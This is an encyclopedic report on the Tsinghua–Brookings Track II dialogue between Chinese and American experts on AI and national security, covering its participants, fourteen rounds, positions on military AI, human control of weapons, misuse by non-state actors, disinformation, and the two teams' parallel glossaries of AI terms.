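# The Tsinghua–Brookings Track II dialogue on AI and national security

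## Who runs the dialogue and how it works

The Tsinghua–Brookings dialogue is a series of unofficial meetings where Chinese and American specialists discuss how artificial intelligence affects national security. Its subjects include weapons that use AI, the risk that a machine error could start or widen a conflict, and the misuse of AI by terrorists and criminals. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University in Beijing runs the dialogue with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. They first met in October 2019 and had completed 14 rounds by June 2026, according to Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. Brookings uses "national security" in its title for the series, while CISS uses "international security".

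DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) defines Track II talks as those led by experts and practitioners outside government, and Track I talks as those held by professional diplomats and other government insiders. The CISS and Brookings teams met in Bali for Track II talks a month after American and Chinese envoys held Track I talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

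Unlike a Track I delegation, a Track II delegation cannot speak for its government or make commitments on its behalf. When the dialogue's founders first described its results, in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (Fu and Allen, 2020), they wrote that the shared understandings reflected the views of the experts involved and not necessarily those of their governments. This lack of authority also makes the format useful to officials. R. David Edelman, a member of the American team, argued in the Brookings podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that experts can explore where two countries' policies might overlap while the governments keep "total deniability". The governments can then take up some of the ideas, or none.

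### Founders and funders

Fu Ying and John Allen started the project. Fu, a former vice foreign minister of China, chaired CISS. Allen, a retired Marine Corps general who had commanded NATO's force in Afghanistan, was president of Brookings.

Participants have given different accounts of how the dialogue began. At a January 2025 webinar, Brookings' *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations Between the United States* (2025), Chris Meserole, an early member of the American team, traced it to about 2018, when there was much talk of an AI arms race in both capitals and the two governments had little trust in each other and almost no channel for discussing the technology. His group also drew on nuclear history, believing that workable nonproliferation norms had first emerged between two powers and then spread. Xiao Qian, deputy director of CISS, recalled that Brookings approached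 Fu after a session on AI governance at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019 and asked whether the two countries' experts could hold their own dialogue. The teams met that October.

The dialogue was funded by the Berggruen Institute, a Los Angeles think tank, and the Minderoo Foundation, the Australian philanthropy of the mining magnate Andrew Forrest. Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue* names both as funders. In January 2025 Colin Kahl, the head of the American delegation, thanked only Minderoo and said the dialogue would not be possible without it. Neither account gives the amount.

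The funders have taken some public part in the dialogue. Fu and Allen listed both among the organisers, and their essays appeared in *Noema*, the Berggruen Institute's magazine. Nils Gilman, a Berggruen vice president, was among the project members who spoke when CISS (2020) presented the first findings at a Tsinghua forum. Forrest opened the 2025 webinar with a slogan for the dialogue, "no harm to citizens", and Kahl stressed Brookings' independence at the same event. There is no public evidence that either funder shaped what the teams agreed.

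Others have since taken over from both founders. CISS (2022) still listed Fu and Allen as project chairs at the sixth round, in April 2022. At the eighth, in September 2023, Kahl gave the American speech that CISS (2023) recorded. Fu now has the title of founding chair, according to the author's note to Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility*, and Da Wei is the centre's director.

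### Who sits at the table

Former officials and think-tank scholars make up the core of the American team. Ryan Hass, director of Brookings' John L. Thornton China Center, was already the US project lead when CISS reported on the fifth round in 2021. He had worked on a state visit by Xi Jinping to the United States while he was in government. Kahl was under secretary of defense for policy in the Biden administration and later took posts at Stanford and Brookings. Edelman, another former official, served in a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity. Meserole directed Brookings' initiative on AI and emerging technology and by 2025 was running the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body concerned with the safety of advanced AI.

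The other Americans include Jacquelyn Schneider, who runs a wargaming programme at Stanford's Hoover Institution and designs many of the exercises. Michael Sellitto, then head of geopolitics and security at the AI company Anthropic, chaired a session at the eighth round and spoke at the tenth. CISS (2024) also lists Jackie Kerr of the US National Defense University as a moderator at the tenth round. The Pentagon runs that university, so the American side has not consisted only of people who have left government.

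Xiao has been the most constant figure on the Chinese side. Xiao attended the first meeting and was still deputy director of CISS in September 2026, when Xiao wrote about the coming official talks in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026). The first Chinese team lead was Li Bin, a professor of international relations at Tsinghua. Zhu Qichao, who works at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology, had taken over by October 2021.

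The membership list of the working group that compiled the Chinese team's 2024 glossary of AI terms gives the fullest view of the team's military side. CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) lists 14 members, half of them CISS staff. Zhu and a second professor, Xie Haibin, come from the National University of Defense Technology. Xu Weidi and Zhang Ling are retired senior colonels who had worked at China's National Defense University. The remaining three are civilian academics, one of whom directs an institute of military law.

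CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024), from four months earlier, lists 17 people, including the two retired colonels and a director at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank, but nobody from the National University of Defense Technology. The list ends with "a few important team members who prefer not to be identified." CISS had already named Zhu in several public notices, so his absence from the list is hard to interpret. Outsiders cannot tell how many serving military employees take part.

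### Fourteen rounds

Most of the round-by-round record comes from CISS, which has posted a short notice after nearly every meeting. The main gap is the seventh round, for which no notice is known and no date or place is public. It appears only in later reports. The earliest, a CISS item on a video meeting of 10 August 2023, mentions that the seventh round had set up a working group on terminology. The date of the third round is also inconsistent. CISS (2020) gave 26–27 October 2020, Beijing time, but later notices gave 31 October. The original notice is dated 30 October, which favours the earlier dates.

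The dates of the twelfth round come from the introduction to a second glossary, CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025). CISS reported the eleventh (CISS, 2024), thirteenth (CISS, 2025) and fourteenth (CISS, 2026) rounds in separate notices.

| Round | Date | Place | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | CISS |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich | CISS |
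| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online | CISS |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | CISS |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | CISS |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | CISS |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Not public | CISS |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | CISS |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | Brookings |
| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | CISS |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | CISS |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | CISS |
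| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | CISS |
| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | CISS |

There is no known public notice of a fifteenth round. That is weak evidence that none has taken place, since CISS announced the Dubai round almost three weeks late and apparently never announced the seventh.

Xiao and Zhu (2024) wrote in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI* that the teams kept holding two dialogues a year even when relations between the two countries were at their lowest point. The dates nearly match this claim. There were three rounds in 2022 and 2023 combined, so one of those years had only one, and there were three in 2024.

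The first meeting was in Beijing, and every later in-person round with a known location has been in a third country. Brookings calls these countries neutral, although Germany and Italy are American allies. Munich is attractive because it hosts the Munich Security Conference, an annual gathering of defence and foreign-policy officials. The second round took place during the conference, and Kahl described the twelfth as a meeting on its sidelines.

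### How a round works

The organisers decide the venue, topics, format and participants by consultation. Each round lasts one or two days and is divided into sessions, with chairs from both teams. Attendance has grown from more than 20 people at the fifth round to more than 40 at the fourteenth. Not every Chinese expert attends every round. Xiao described a pool of 20 to 30 people who contribute in some way and meet among themselves between rounds.

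Much of the method is meant to get participants to depart from their prepared positions. Before the early rounds, each team wrote memos for the other, and Meserole thought the most useful were those on how AI systems fail. The reasoning is that if one side believes the other doesn't understand the technology's weaknesses, it will expect the other to rush unsafe systems into service and will have a reason to cut corners itself. A memo showing that the other side does understand those weaknesses removes part of that reason.

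Schneider's scenarios serve a similar purpose. They began as short hypothetical cases and grew into games in which Chinese and American players were on the same team. Schneider wrote them so that nobody could tell which country had caused the accident, which let the players discuss an unintended escalation without first having to defend their own government. The two sides also took turns writing the cases, and each side revealed its greatest fears through the cases it chose to write. The games exposed disagreements as well as shared worries.

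The teams also had dinners together. Meserole admitted that this sounds basic, but thought it mattered that they had met twice in person before the pandemic moved the talks online for at least four rounds.

The dialogue began with an explicit confidentiality rule. Fu and Allen wrote in December 2020 that the teams had agreed to keep their discussions and findings confidential until then. But CISS's notice of the third round, dated seven weeks earlier, had already listed the topics and some points of general agreement.

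Publication since then has been selective. At the fifth round, some experts pressed for more of the work to be made public, and at the sixth the teams agreed to release outcomes "in due course". CISS published an interim report and Brookings published a commentary in the spring of 2024, and the teams later published the glossaries side by side. The notices give topics, chairs and broad conclusions, but they rarely attribute an argument to a particular expert and almost never describe a disagreement in detail.

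### Close to government

Xiao and Zhu wrote that the two institutions invited official observers, sent summary reports to government departments and kept officials informed of progress. The observers bring the dialogue somewhat closer to what diplomats sometimes call Track 1.5, meaning meetings that mix officials with outsiders.

The argument for such closeness is that ideas have to reach someone who can use them. A former senior American official made this argument to DefenseScoop when discussing a separate US–China Track II series on AI, which met in Thailand in May 2024. The official said good Track II talks have some connection to Track I, often through former officials who can "debrief over a beer" with old colleagues. The American team in that series met Pentagon officials before the trip and planned to do so again afterwards. Edelman added that people in government don't have time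 to discuss one subject for a hundred hours and depend on outsiders to do that work. Military experience also improves the talks themselves, because a professor at a military university or a former Pentagon policy chief is more likely than a civilian academic to know which proposals a defence ministry would dismiss at once.

Participants' closeness to government limits their independence. An employee of a military university cannot easily criticise that military's policy in front of foreigners, and a former official who hopes to return to government also has reason to be cautious. When such people agree on something, it may show that two expert communities have reached the same judgment, or only that neither government objects to the wording. The second would still be useful to know, but readers cannot tell from the published notices which explanation is right. Closeness to government also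 does not make participants spokespeople. Asked at the 2025 webinar how the two militaries' approaches to AI compared, Schneider replied that nobody on the panel or in the dialogue could speak directly for either military.

The former official who spoke to DefenseScoop assumed that someone at every meeting in the Thailand series was there to collect intelligence on the Americans. The official did not much mind, because the Americans wanted their views to reach Beijing and an intelligence report would get them there faster.

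## Limits on military AI and misuse by non-state actors

The first three rounds concerned AI-enabled military systems. In the essays that Fu and Allen published in December 2020, Allen listed four questions that the teams had worked on:

- Should AI-enabled weapons face new limits on what they may attack, and should some areas be free of AI altogether?
- How can proportionality and human oversight keep these weapons from escalating a conflict by accident?
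- What data may militaries use to train the weapons, and should countries agree not to corrupt each other's training data?
- What part should the United States and China play in building international norms?

A machine-learning system learns to recognise targets from labelled examples, so an enemy who tampers with the examples could make it mistake civilian targets for military ones. Fu also worried that another country could contaminate reconnaissance data, misleading commanders into moving forces in response to something that isn't there. Fu wanted rules for how militaries collect, label and check their training data.

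### Distinction and proportionality

Both teams relied on two principles from the law of war. Distinction requires the parties to a conflict to tell civilians from combatants and to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

Suppose a drone with AI target recognition is searching a village for a mortar crew, and a farmer picks up a rifle someone dropped on the road. The farmer is still a civilian, so the principle of distinction forbids a strike. A camera can detect the rifle but not the farmer's intentions. Zhu Rongsheng, a CISS researcher, attributes this objection to the roboticist Noel Sharkey in a Chinese-language paper on the militarisation of AI, Zhu (2021), *人工智能军事化的挑战及中美合作应对探讨*.

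Suppose the drone finds the real mortar crew beside a house full of people. The software has classified the target correctly, but the strike could still be unlawful. Someone has to estimate how many residents would die and judge what destroying the mortar would gain. That gain depends on the wider battle, which target-recognition software does not model.

The US National Security Commission on AI was fairly optimistic about such weapons. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, the commissioners argued that more accurate recognition could reduce misidentification, the leading cause of inadvertent engagements. They required that a human authorise the use and that engineers design and test the system properly. Better accuracy helps much more in the case of the farmer than in the case of the house. Fu thought that AI-enabled weapons could hardly judge which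 attacks were necessary or proportionate, and that commanders therefore had to keep the initiative.

Fu also used proportionality in a broader sense, drawn from the UN Charter's rules on self-defence. A state defending itself must match the scale of its force to the seriousness of the attack. This sense is more relevant to escalation, because a strike that harms no civilians can still be an excessive response to a border incident.

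### A ban or a scale of autonomy

Some experts want to ban weapons that can identify and kill people autonomously, because they believe no weapon should have power over human life. Fu thought a total ban unlikely because governments would struggle to agree, negotiations would take a long time, and AI was developing so fast that its military use was "all but inevitable". Fu preferred to require the weapons to comply with existing international law.

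Later assessments support the forecast. Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2023) concluded in *International Security Challenges and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that no single approach to governance, including a full ban, could dominate in the short term. A major global convention still looked unlikely in the near future, according to *‘Machine warfare is coming’*, Yang's report on a Tsinghua lecture by Robin Geiss, director of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research. These assessments do not rebut the moral case for a ban. China and the United States also have some control over whether the forecast comes true, since a ban without them would have little effect.

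The Chinese team proposed grading weapons by their autonomy instead. Fu gave five possible levels: semi-automated, partially automated, conditionally automated, highly automated and fully automated. Fu hoped clear levels would make it easier to specify what people must do and to manage the weapons accordingly.

Fu's essay names the levels without defining them. The last four names resemble those in the car industry's scale for self-driving, but weapons are harder to rank on a single scale. A cruise missile may navigate for hundreds of kilometres to a target that a person chose, while a fixed gun may select its own targets without ever moving. Which of them ranks higher depends on which function counts most, and a single grade would not show how that was decided.

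By the end of 2021, Chinese and American experts had suggested several ways of classifying military AI. According to Zhu Rongsheng, these schemes generally prohibited the use of AI in nuclear weapons, as well as machines that could evolve by themselves and attack people autonomously. If the prohibition covers only machines that can do both, it would not cover a weapon that selected human targets but never altered its own software.

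### What the teams affirmed

In 2020 the two teams affirmed three things, which Allen set out:

- The use of AI-enabled weapons should comply with customary and international law, particularly distinction and proportionality. Developers and operators should receive training and bear responsibility for compliance.
- The weapons should operate under "appropriate human oversight or control", particularly given their technical limitations.
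- The two sides should hold further dialogues on the risks of AI and how to respond to them.

The legal commitment mostly restates duties that already bind both countries. Its clearest addition is that it holds developers responsible as well as operators. The commitment on oversight is much more open to interpretation. It sets no threshold for what is "appropriate", and "oversight or control" allows either. An officer who approves every target could satisfy it, and so perhaps could one who watches fifty drones on a screen with a few seconds to stop them. The teams did not say how much time or information the officer needs.

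After reporting that both sides had agreed on restraint, Fu went further and wrote that countries should prohibit decision aids "not cognizant of responsibility or risk". Allen's list has no such prohibition, so it is unclear whether the Americans accepted it. Taken literally, the prohibition could rule out every AI decision aid, since no software bears responsibility as a commander does.

The understanding on nuclear weapons is more specific. Brookings reported in April 2024 that the teams agreed humans, not AI-enabled systems, must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons. The two countries' leaders endorsed a similar principle that November.

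A president could keep the final decision on using nuclear weapons while AI detected the incoming missiles, estimated their number and ranked the possible responses. With only minutes to choose, the president would depend heavily on those outputs. Qi Haotian of Peking University similarly argues in the June 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues that AI enters strategic systems at many points, so controlling the launch decision is only part of the problem. In the same collection, Sun Chenghao of CISS calls a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications unrealistic and says both sides should consider AI's possible benefits. Sun would break deployment and decision-making into steps and look for uses that both countries could rule out.

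Human control of the final decision also does not restrict AI elsewhere in the military. Zhu Rongsheng complained in 2021 that American officials promised human control of nuclear launches while the US Air Force added AI to the B-2, a bomber that can carry nuclear weapons. Qi warns that better AI reconnaissance could help the stronger side find the weaker side's nuclear forces. The weaker side might then feel pressure to use them before losing them, even with a human making the decision.

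### Verification and trust

Some of the disagreements became public at the January 2025 Brookings webinar. Schneider said the United States had published policies on military AI, but the Americans were still waiting for similar public statements from the Chinese side.

China's December 2021 position paper on military AI is a diplomatic appeal that urges all countries to act prudently. By contrast, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as Qi describes it in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, requires designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. Qi calls China's approach "somewhat more explicitly regulatory" but cites no comparable rule that binds the Chinese military.

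Participants also disagreed about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or exceeds human thinking across most tasks. Hass had the impression that the Chinese experts were more sceptical that it would arrive soon, or at all. Lu Chuanying doubted that existing methods would produce it. Dong Ting of CISS attributed the difference partly to a Chinese tradition that treats knowledge as gradual accumulation, and partly to Chinese investors who want quicker returns. Xiao Qian said that scientists in China were themselves divided. Schneider thought leaders' beliefs mattered more than the technical answer, because a leader who trusts a system enough may hand it decisions about war, and human control could then disappear without any malfunction.

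Lu, who had played in the dialogue's war games, recalled that almost everyone wanted to keep a human in the loop. Xu (2025), in *Dialogue turns spotlight on human-centered AI use*, quoted Lu's warning that AI's uncertainties could lead to escalation. Lu also pointed to cyberspace, where countries had worked out norms of responsible behaviour but had no good technical way to check compliance, and ended up accusing one another of breaking them.

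Members of both delegations addressed that problem in a set of essays on governing military AI. Melanie Sisson of Brookings opened the exchange with *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, which divides an AI-powered military crisis into initiation, action, effect and response. For example, interference might distort a drone's sensor data, leading the drone to fire on a ship, kill sailors and provoke their navy to retaliate. If the navy also uses AI, the retaliation creates another opportunity for failure.

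Governments can't guard against every such sequence, so Sisson asks how they should choose which to address first. They could multiply each crisis's probability by its seriousness, but there is no accepted way to estimate the probability. They could count the scenarios in which each type of system might fail, though nobody can foresee them all. Or they could start with the technologies closest to deployment. Sun favours concentrating on mature systems while still watching the others, because an immature technology may suddenly come into use.

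Kahl thought that agreement on priorities would still leave a verification problem. Military AI software may run on civilian networks, and an observer can't easily tell a drone with AI from one without it. Inspections intrusive enough to settle the matter could expose weaknesses or help spies. Kahl therefore looked for steps that would be useful without full verification:

- a shared classification of AI failures and incidents
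- notice of peacetime exercises with drone swarms and other AI-enabled systems
- an exchange of testing principles, but not code
- a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems
- a requirement that a human approve any use of weapons during routine encounters, such as air intercepts

Kahl's rule would require a person to approve before a weapon fires, but it would apply only in peacetime and routine encounters. The 2020 wording, "appropriate oversight", is much less exact and might allow a person merely to watch.

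Sun warns that in many systems the human role amounts to formal approval or symbolic supervision, with little real chance to intervene. Sun would require human involvement or supervision in nuclear command and lethal targeting but allow some surveillance and logistics systems to run without constant human control.

In reply, Xiao puts more weight on politics, arguing that China and the United States are in a security dilemma, where each side's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe, and that rebuilding basic trust is the only viable way out. China, Xiao says, views American export controls and investment restrictions as attempts to contain its AI development. Kahl's measures don't require that dispute to end first, and on Kahl's view limited notifications could help build trust. Xiao's argument implies that governments that distrust each other this much may never agree to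 notifications, or may doubt the ones they receive.

Both Chinese authors call for "red lines", but they mean different things by the term. Sun wants the major powers to agree on military uses of AI that nobody may adopt. Xiao wants each side to mark the sensitive areas where cooperation is impossible, and to stop expanding those areas, so that the two can work together elsewhere.

### Misuse by non-state actors

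Allen mentioned in 2020 that non-state actors might exploit AI-enabled weapons. By 2026 the concern had widened to include general-purpose models that anyone can use cheaply. *AI risks from non-state actors*, by Kyle Chan of Brookings, is the lead essay in a set of four from January 2026 and builds on remarks Kahl made at the latest round. It describes "malicious uplift", the extra capacity for harm that AI gives an individual, terrorist network or criminal group. Chan's examples include cyberattacks, fraud by impersonation, cheap autonomous drones, and help with biological or chemical weapons.

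The evidence of AI misuse by non-state actors is more direct for cyberattacks than for biological and chemical weapons. In March 2026 CISS published a Chinese-language collection on the subject, *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), in which Xiao cites AI companies' findings that attackers already use their tools in real cyberattacks. The evidence on biological and chemical weapons comes mostly from tests. Several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would significantly help novices. Xiao also cites a RAND study in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate technical guidance relating to a dangerous virus. Such a test shows that a model can convey specialist knowledge, but not that a novice could complete the laboratory work. Qi argues in reply to Chan that AI biological tools are most worrying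 where laboratory oversight is weak and materials are easy to obtain.

Chan proposes common safety guidelines for American and Chinese models, including limits on outputs related to cyber, chemical and biological attacks. The aim is to prevent "safety arbitrage", in which a malicious user looks for the least restrictive system in either country.

Safeguards work best when a company runs the model on its own servers and can refuse a request. They work much less well for open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters for others to download and modify. Xiao notes in the collection by Lu and colleagues that users can strip the safeguards from such a model, and that its developer then has little idea what they do with it. Closed models also carry risks, because they concentrate power in a few companies and people can still misuse them. Xiao argues that developers should base release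 decisions on a model's capabilities rather than simply choose between open and closed. They should restrict the release of models that have shown dangerous biological, chemical or nuclear capabilities, in Xiao's view.

Xiao's colleagues Lu and Sun would go further. Lu wants a binding international agreement, partly modelled on the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, with minimum standards for reviewing the security of open-source models. Sun would place highly capable models under multilateral export controls and require cloud companies to check who is training large models on their machines. Sun thinks American export controls provide some protection but mainly serve to win the technology race. The Chinese contributors have no single position on open models, however. Qi warns against broad limits on the spread of AI because they could hold back developing countries.

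In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the American experts MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the governments to exchange technical practices on shared risks but leave open-source policy out of official talks. That would make the talks easier to hold, but it would leave one of the main ways around Chan's guidelines unaddressed.

### Sharing information

Chan also wants the two countries to share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their prompts, their patterns of behaviour and the groups they may belong to. The two countries' limited cooperation on terrorism, cybercrime and drugs offers some precedent. Qi prefers to start smaller, with technical exchanges between regulators and research institutions.

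Sun's counterterrorism plan, in the collection by Lu and colleagues, is much broader. It would combine communications metadata, financial flows and travel records from different countries to trace terrorist networks. Sun admits that the major powers hesitate to share intelligence for fear of exposing sensitive data. Sun says such measures should not systematically violate privacy or free speech, but warns that too much emphasis on privacy could weaken the fight against terrorism.

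The governments would have to agree on who counts as a non-state actor before they could share names. Chan uses the term for individuals, terrorists, criminals and other malicious groups. Li Qiang, a specialist in military law who wrote the collection's essay on Chinese regulation, uses it in the widest sense, which includes companies, universities and non-governmental organisations. Li's list of threats ranges from terrorist attacks to efforts to split a country. An American agency might share details of a suspected bomb-maker but refuse to discuss a political organisation. Neither Chan nor Li offers a common test for distinguishing such cases.

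Li describes more modest sharing inside China, where the AI industry is developing standards for exchanging information about security threats. In July 2025, 18 companies also disclosed 43 safety practices under voluntary commitments. Technical descriptions of an attack need not identify anyone, so they are probably easier to share across borders than lists of suspects.

### Whether two countries are enough

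The case for starting with the United States and China is that their companies build most of the leading models and the largest computing clusters are located there. In a reply to Chan, Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, accepts this but calls bilateral cooperation necessary and far from sufficient. Zheng argues that nuclear non-proliferation worked partly because states could control scarce materials, whereas AI is cheap, easy to copy and already in commercial use. Zheng wants the two countries to agree on a few red lines and then take them to the United Nations.

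Michael O'Hanlon of Brookings is also doubtful, but his reason is that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that inspectors look for in nuclear arms control. He supports Chan's proposals and suggests screening customers who seek advanced DNA-synthesis tools, but expects such efforts to work only if the major powers stop turning advanced technology against one another. O'Hanlon ends the essay by urging China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence that both can accept. That makes success depend on one of the hardest disputes between Washington and Beijing, whereas Qi wants cooperation on specific technical dangers to go ahead without a wider political settlement.

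The authors agree most on emergency communication. Chan proposes a hotline in case a non-state actor attacks one country and makes the attack appear to come from the other. Chan repeated the idea in Hass and Chan's *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?* before the May 2026 summit. In the June collection by Xiao and colleagues, Qi proposes a narrower channel that officials would use to establish whether an AI-related anomaly was real, faked or spreading, leaving the question of blame for later. They would exchange a short standard message giving the time, the sector affected, any signs of deception and the steps taken to contain the problem.

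### Disinformation

Dong applies the same idea of buying time to false videos and other synthetic media. Dong writes in the June collection that disinformation has "barely entered the conversation" between the two countries and usually comes up as an accusation. But Schneider recalled scenarios from the dialogue about AI-enabled disinformation, and Brookings raised deepfakes in April 2024 as a subject for official talks.

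Someone can make a convincing fake video in minutes, while experts may need days or weeks to check whether it is real. Dong compares this delay with one during the Cuban Missile Crisis, when a message from Khrushchev took nearly twelve hours to reach Kennedy and be decoded.

Dong proposes expanding existing crisis channels to give both governments a few hours to consult before they respond politically to AI-generated content. Dong also wants each country's tools to read the source labels that the other's AI systems attach to images and video. Labels would help with material from cooperative companies, but a determined forger could use a tool that adds none.

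Dong's remaining proposal is that each government publish more authoritative records on US–China relations in machine-readable form, so that chatbots have credible primary sources to draw on. This is fairly straightforward for treaties and official statements, but on Taiwan or a collision at sea, each government would regard its own account as authoritative.

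## How the American and Chinese glossaries differ

Many of the teams' shared positions depend on terms such as "human control", and the two sides don't always mean the same thing by them. Kahl said at Brookings' 2025 webinar that participants noticed early on that they could not understand each other's views precisely without shared definitions of the main AI terms. So they wrote two glossaries, one American and one Chinese, and published them side by side.

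### Two lists with the same headings

The American and Chinese glossaries share mostly their headings. For example, both have a heading for the "chain of decision", the steps that lead to an attack on a target. The Chinese team defines six steps, from identifying the target to resetting the task. The American team names the same six steps in its heading but instead defines four terms from US targeting doctrine, such as "positive identification". People often describe the two lists as a single document. Andrew Forrest called the result a "common glossary" at the webinar, and Xu reported for *China Daily* that it was a "shared glossary" that gave experts from both countries a common framework.

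The introduction to the American glossary, Brookings (2024), explains that the teams kept the lists separate to gain "a precise understanding of each other's intended meanings". A shared definition could have hidden differences by adopting only one side's meaning or by being vague enough to cover both. For example, in American usage, a "decision point" is a time and place at which a commander expects to make a key decision. The nearest Chinese military term refers to the act of deciding, in which the commander receives an order, works out what the superior intends, judges the situation and settles on a course of action.

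Xiao Qian seems to have hoped for a joint glossary rather than parallel ones. Xiao told the webinar that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council had published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussions. This encouraged the team to think that China and the United States could reach some consensus on a joint AI glossary. The parallel format may therefore be partly a fallback. It was certainly quicker than the nuclear glossary, since the first lists came out about a year after CISS first mentioned the working group.

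### Three editions

| Edition | Brookings | CISS | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 August 2024 | 30 August 2024 | Weapons, autonomy, command, and how people and machines work together |
| Second | 15 March 2025 | 22 March 2025 | Nine terms about risk |
| Third | 20 January 2026 | 20 January 2026 | Loss of control |

The second edition resulted from the Munich round in February 2025. According to CISS, the two sides proposed 20 terms at that round, and each side then defined nine of them. The American side defined catastrophic risk, existential risk, AI controllability, AI governability, intentional escalation, unintentional escalation, strategic stability, dual-use technology and "out of control AI-powered military crisis". No public list of the other 11 terms is known.

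Neither glossary is official. Brookings says that its definitions are not authoritative and that government policy will supersede them. The Chinese working group called its first list "interim findings".

Both teams still borrowed heavily from their governments. The Americans quote the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms, its directive on autonomous weapons and the US standards agency. The Chinese cite the People's Liberation Army's own dictionary, national technical standards and a working paper on autonomous weapons that China submitted to UN talks in 2022. Readers therefore have to check the footnotes to tell which entries are government positions and which are the scholars' own wording.

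### Autonomous weapons

The American definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. It covers any weapon that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if a human supervisor can override it.

CISS gives no direct equivalent. Its entry quotes the 2022 working paper, which would prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. Unacceptable weapons have at least five features:

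- **Lethality:** they carry enough firepower to kill.
- **Full autonomy:** no human intervenes or has control at any time during the mission.
- **No means of termination:** nobody can stop them after activation.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** they attack regardless of the conditions, the place or the target.
- **Evolution:** they learn from their surroundings and expand their functions in ways that people did not predict.

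Acceptable weapons may be highly autonomous, but they must always be under human control, let people intervene at any time and comply with the law of war.

Neither team tested its definitions on examples, so this case and the later ones are hypothetical. A navy launches a drone that searches a stretch of coast, picks out a missile launcher by itself and attacks it. An operator watches throughout and can recall the drone until the last second. Under the American definitions, the drone is an autonomous weapon. Under the Chinese ones, it can't be unacceptable, because someone can stop it, and it is probably acceptable if it also complies with the law of war.

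If the navy builds the same drone without a recall link, the American answer doesn't change, but the Chinese answer becomes unclear. The drone isn't acceptable, because nobody can stop it. But it attacks only missile launchers and its software never changes, so it lacks two of the five features of an unacceptable weapon. If a weapon needs all five to be unacceptable, as the wording suggests, this drone belongs in neither class.

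The autonomous weapons that China wants to prohibit as "unacceptable" are a very small class, though an American might take the proposal as support for a broad ban. The class may even be empty, since few militaries would want a weapon they could neither stop nor predict. The working paper opposes general prohibitions on the ground that they could damage countries' legitimate defence.

The two definitions also serve different purposes. The American one is a neutral description of a type of weapon, and the rest of the directive sets the rules for its use. The Chinese categories are a proposal about which weapons to ban. The two agree on at least one common case, a reconnaissance drone that flies itself but never attacks. It isn't an autonomous weapon under the American definition, and the Chinese paper says its autonomy raises no humanitarian concern.

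### Meaningful human control

The American entry quotes a three-part definition from a 2015 primer by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Operators must make informed and conscious decisions about using the weapon. They must have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that their action is lawful. The weapon's design and testing and the operators' training must ensure effective control.

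CISS says that meaningful human control is "not an official military term" but a concept from scholars' papers. The Americans also took their definition from scholars, and they separately list the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Chinese team understands the term to mean that humans confirm what the weapon is doing at critical points in the mission, such as target verification, lock-on and the moment before the strike.

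An officer might press "confirm" at all three points while seeing only a grey shape on a screen and the label "hostile". This seems to satisfy the Chinese definition but fails the American one, because the officer doesn't know enough to judge whether the strike is lawful.

The reverse can also happen. A well-trained captain has good intelligence about a group of enemy warships, far from any civilian vessel, and fires a thoroughly tested missile at them. Half an hour later, the missile selects one of the ships. The captain made an informed decision and could meet all three American conditions, but no human confirmed the target just before the strike.

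Another entry in the Chinese list covers some of what is missing. CISS defines "controllability", which it also calls "human control", as building human judgment into an AI system's research, development, deployment and use. People must be able to direct, supervise, suspend or terminate the system, and a human must bear final responsibility.

The Americans divide this idea between two terms. They define "controllability" as the ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decisions and output. They place the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly under "governability". An American and a Chinese expert could therefore agree that a weapon must be "controllable" even though only the Chinese expert's definition expressly requires an off switch.

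Translation also causes problems. The Chinese edition of the CISS glossary uses a phrase that literally means "purposeful human control". It also says that humans give the *final* confirmation at each critical point, while the English edition says only that they confirm. Chinese officials use another phrase. A March 2026 statement by Jiang Bin, a spokesperson for China's defence ministry, appeared under a headline calling for "human primacy" in military AI.

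### Catastrophic and existential risk

The American team defined these two terms with numbers. A catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do at least one of two things to a nation:

- permanently harm at least 20% of its population
- make at least 50% of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable immediately, though not necessarily permanently

An existential risk has the same thresholds for the whole world.

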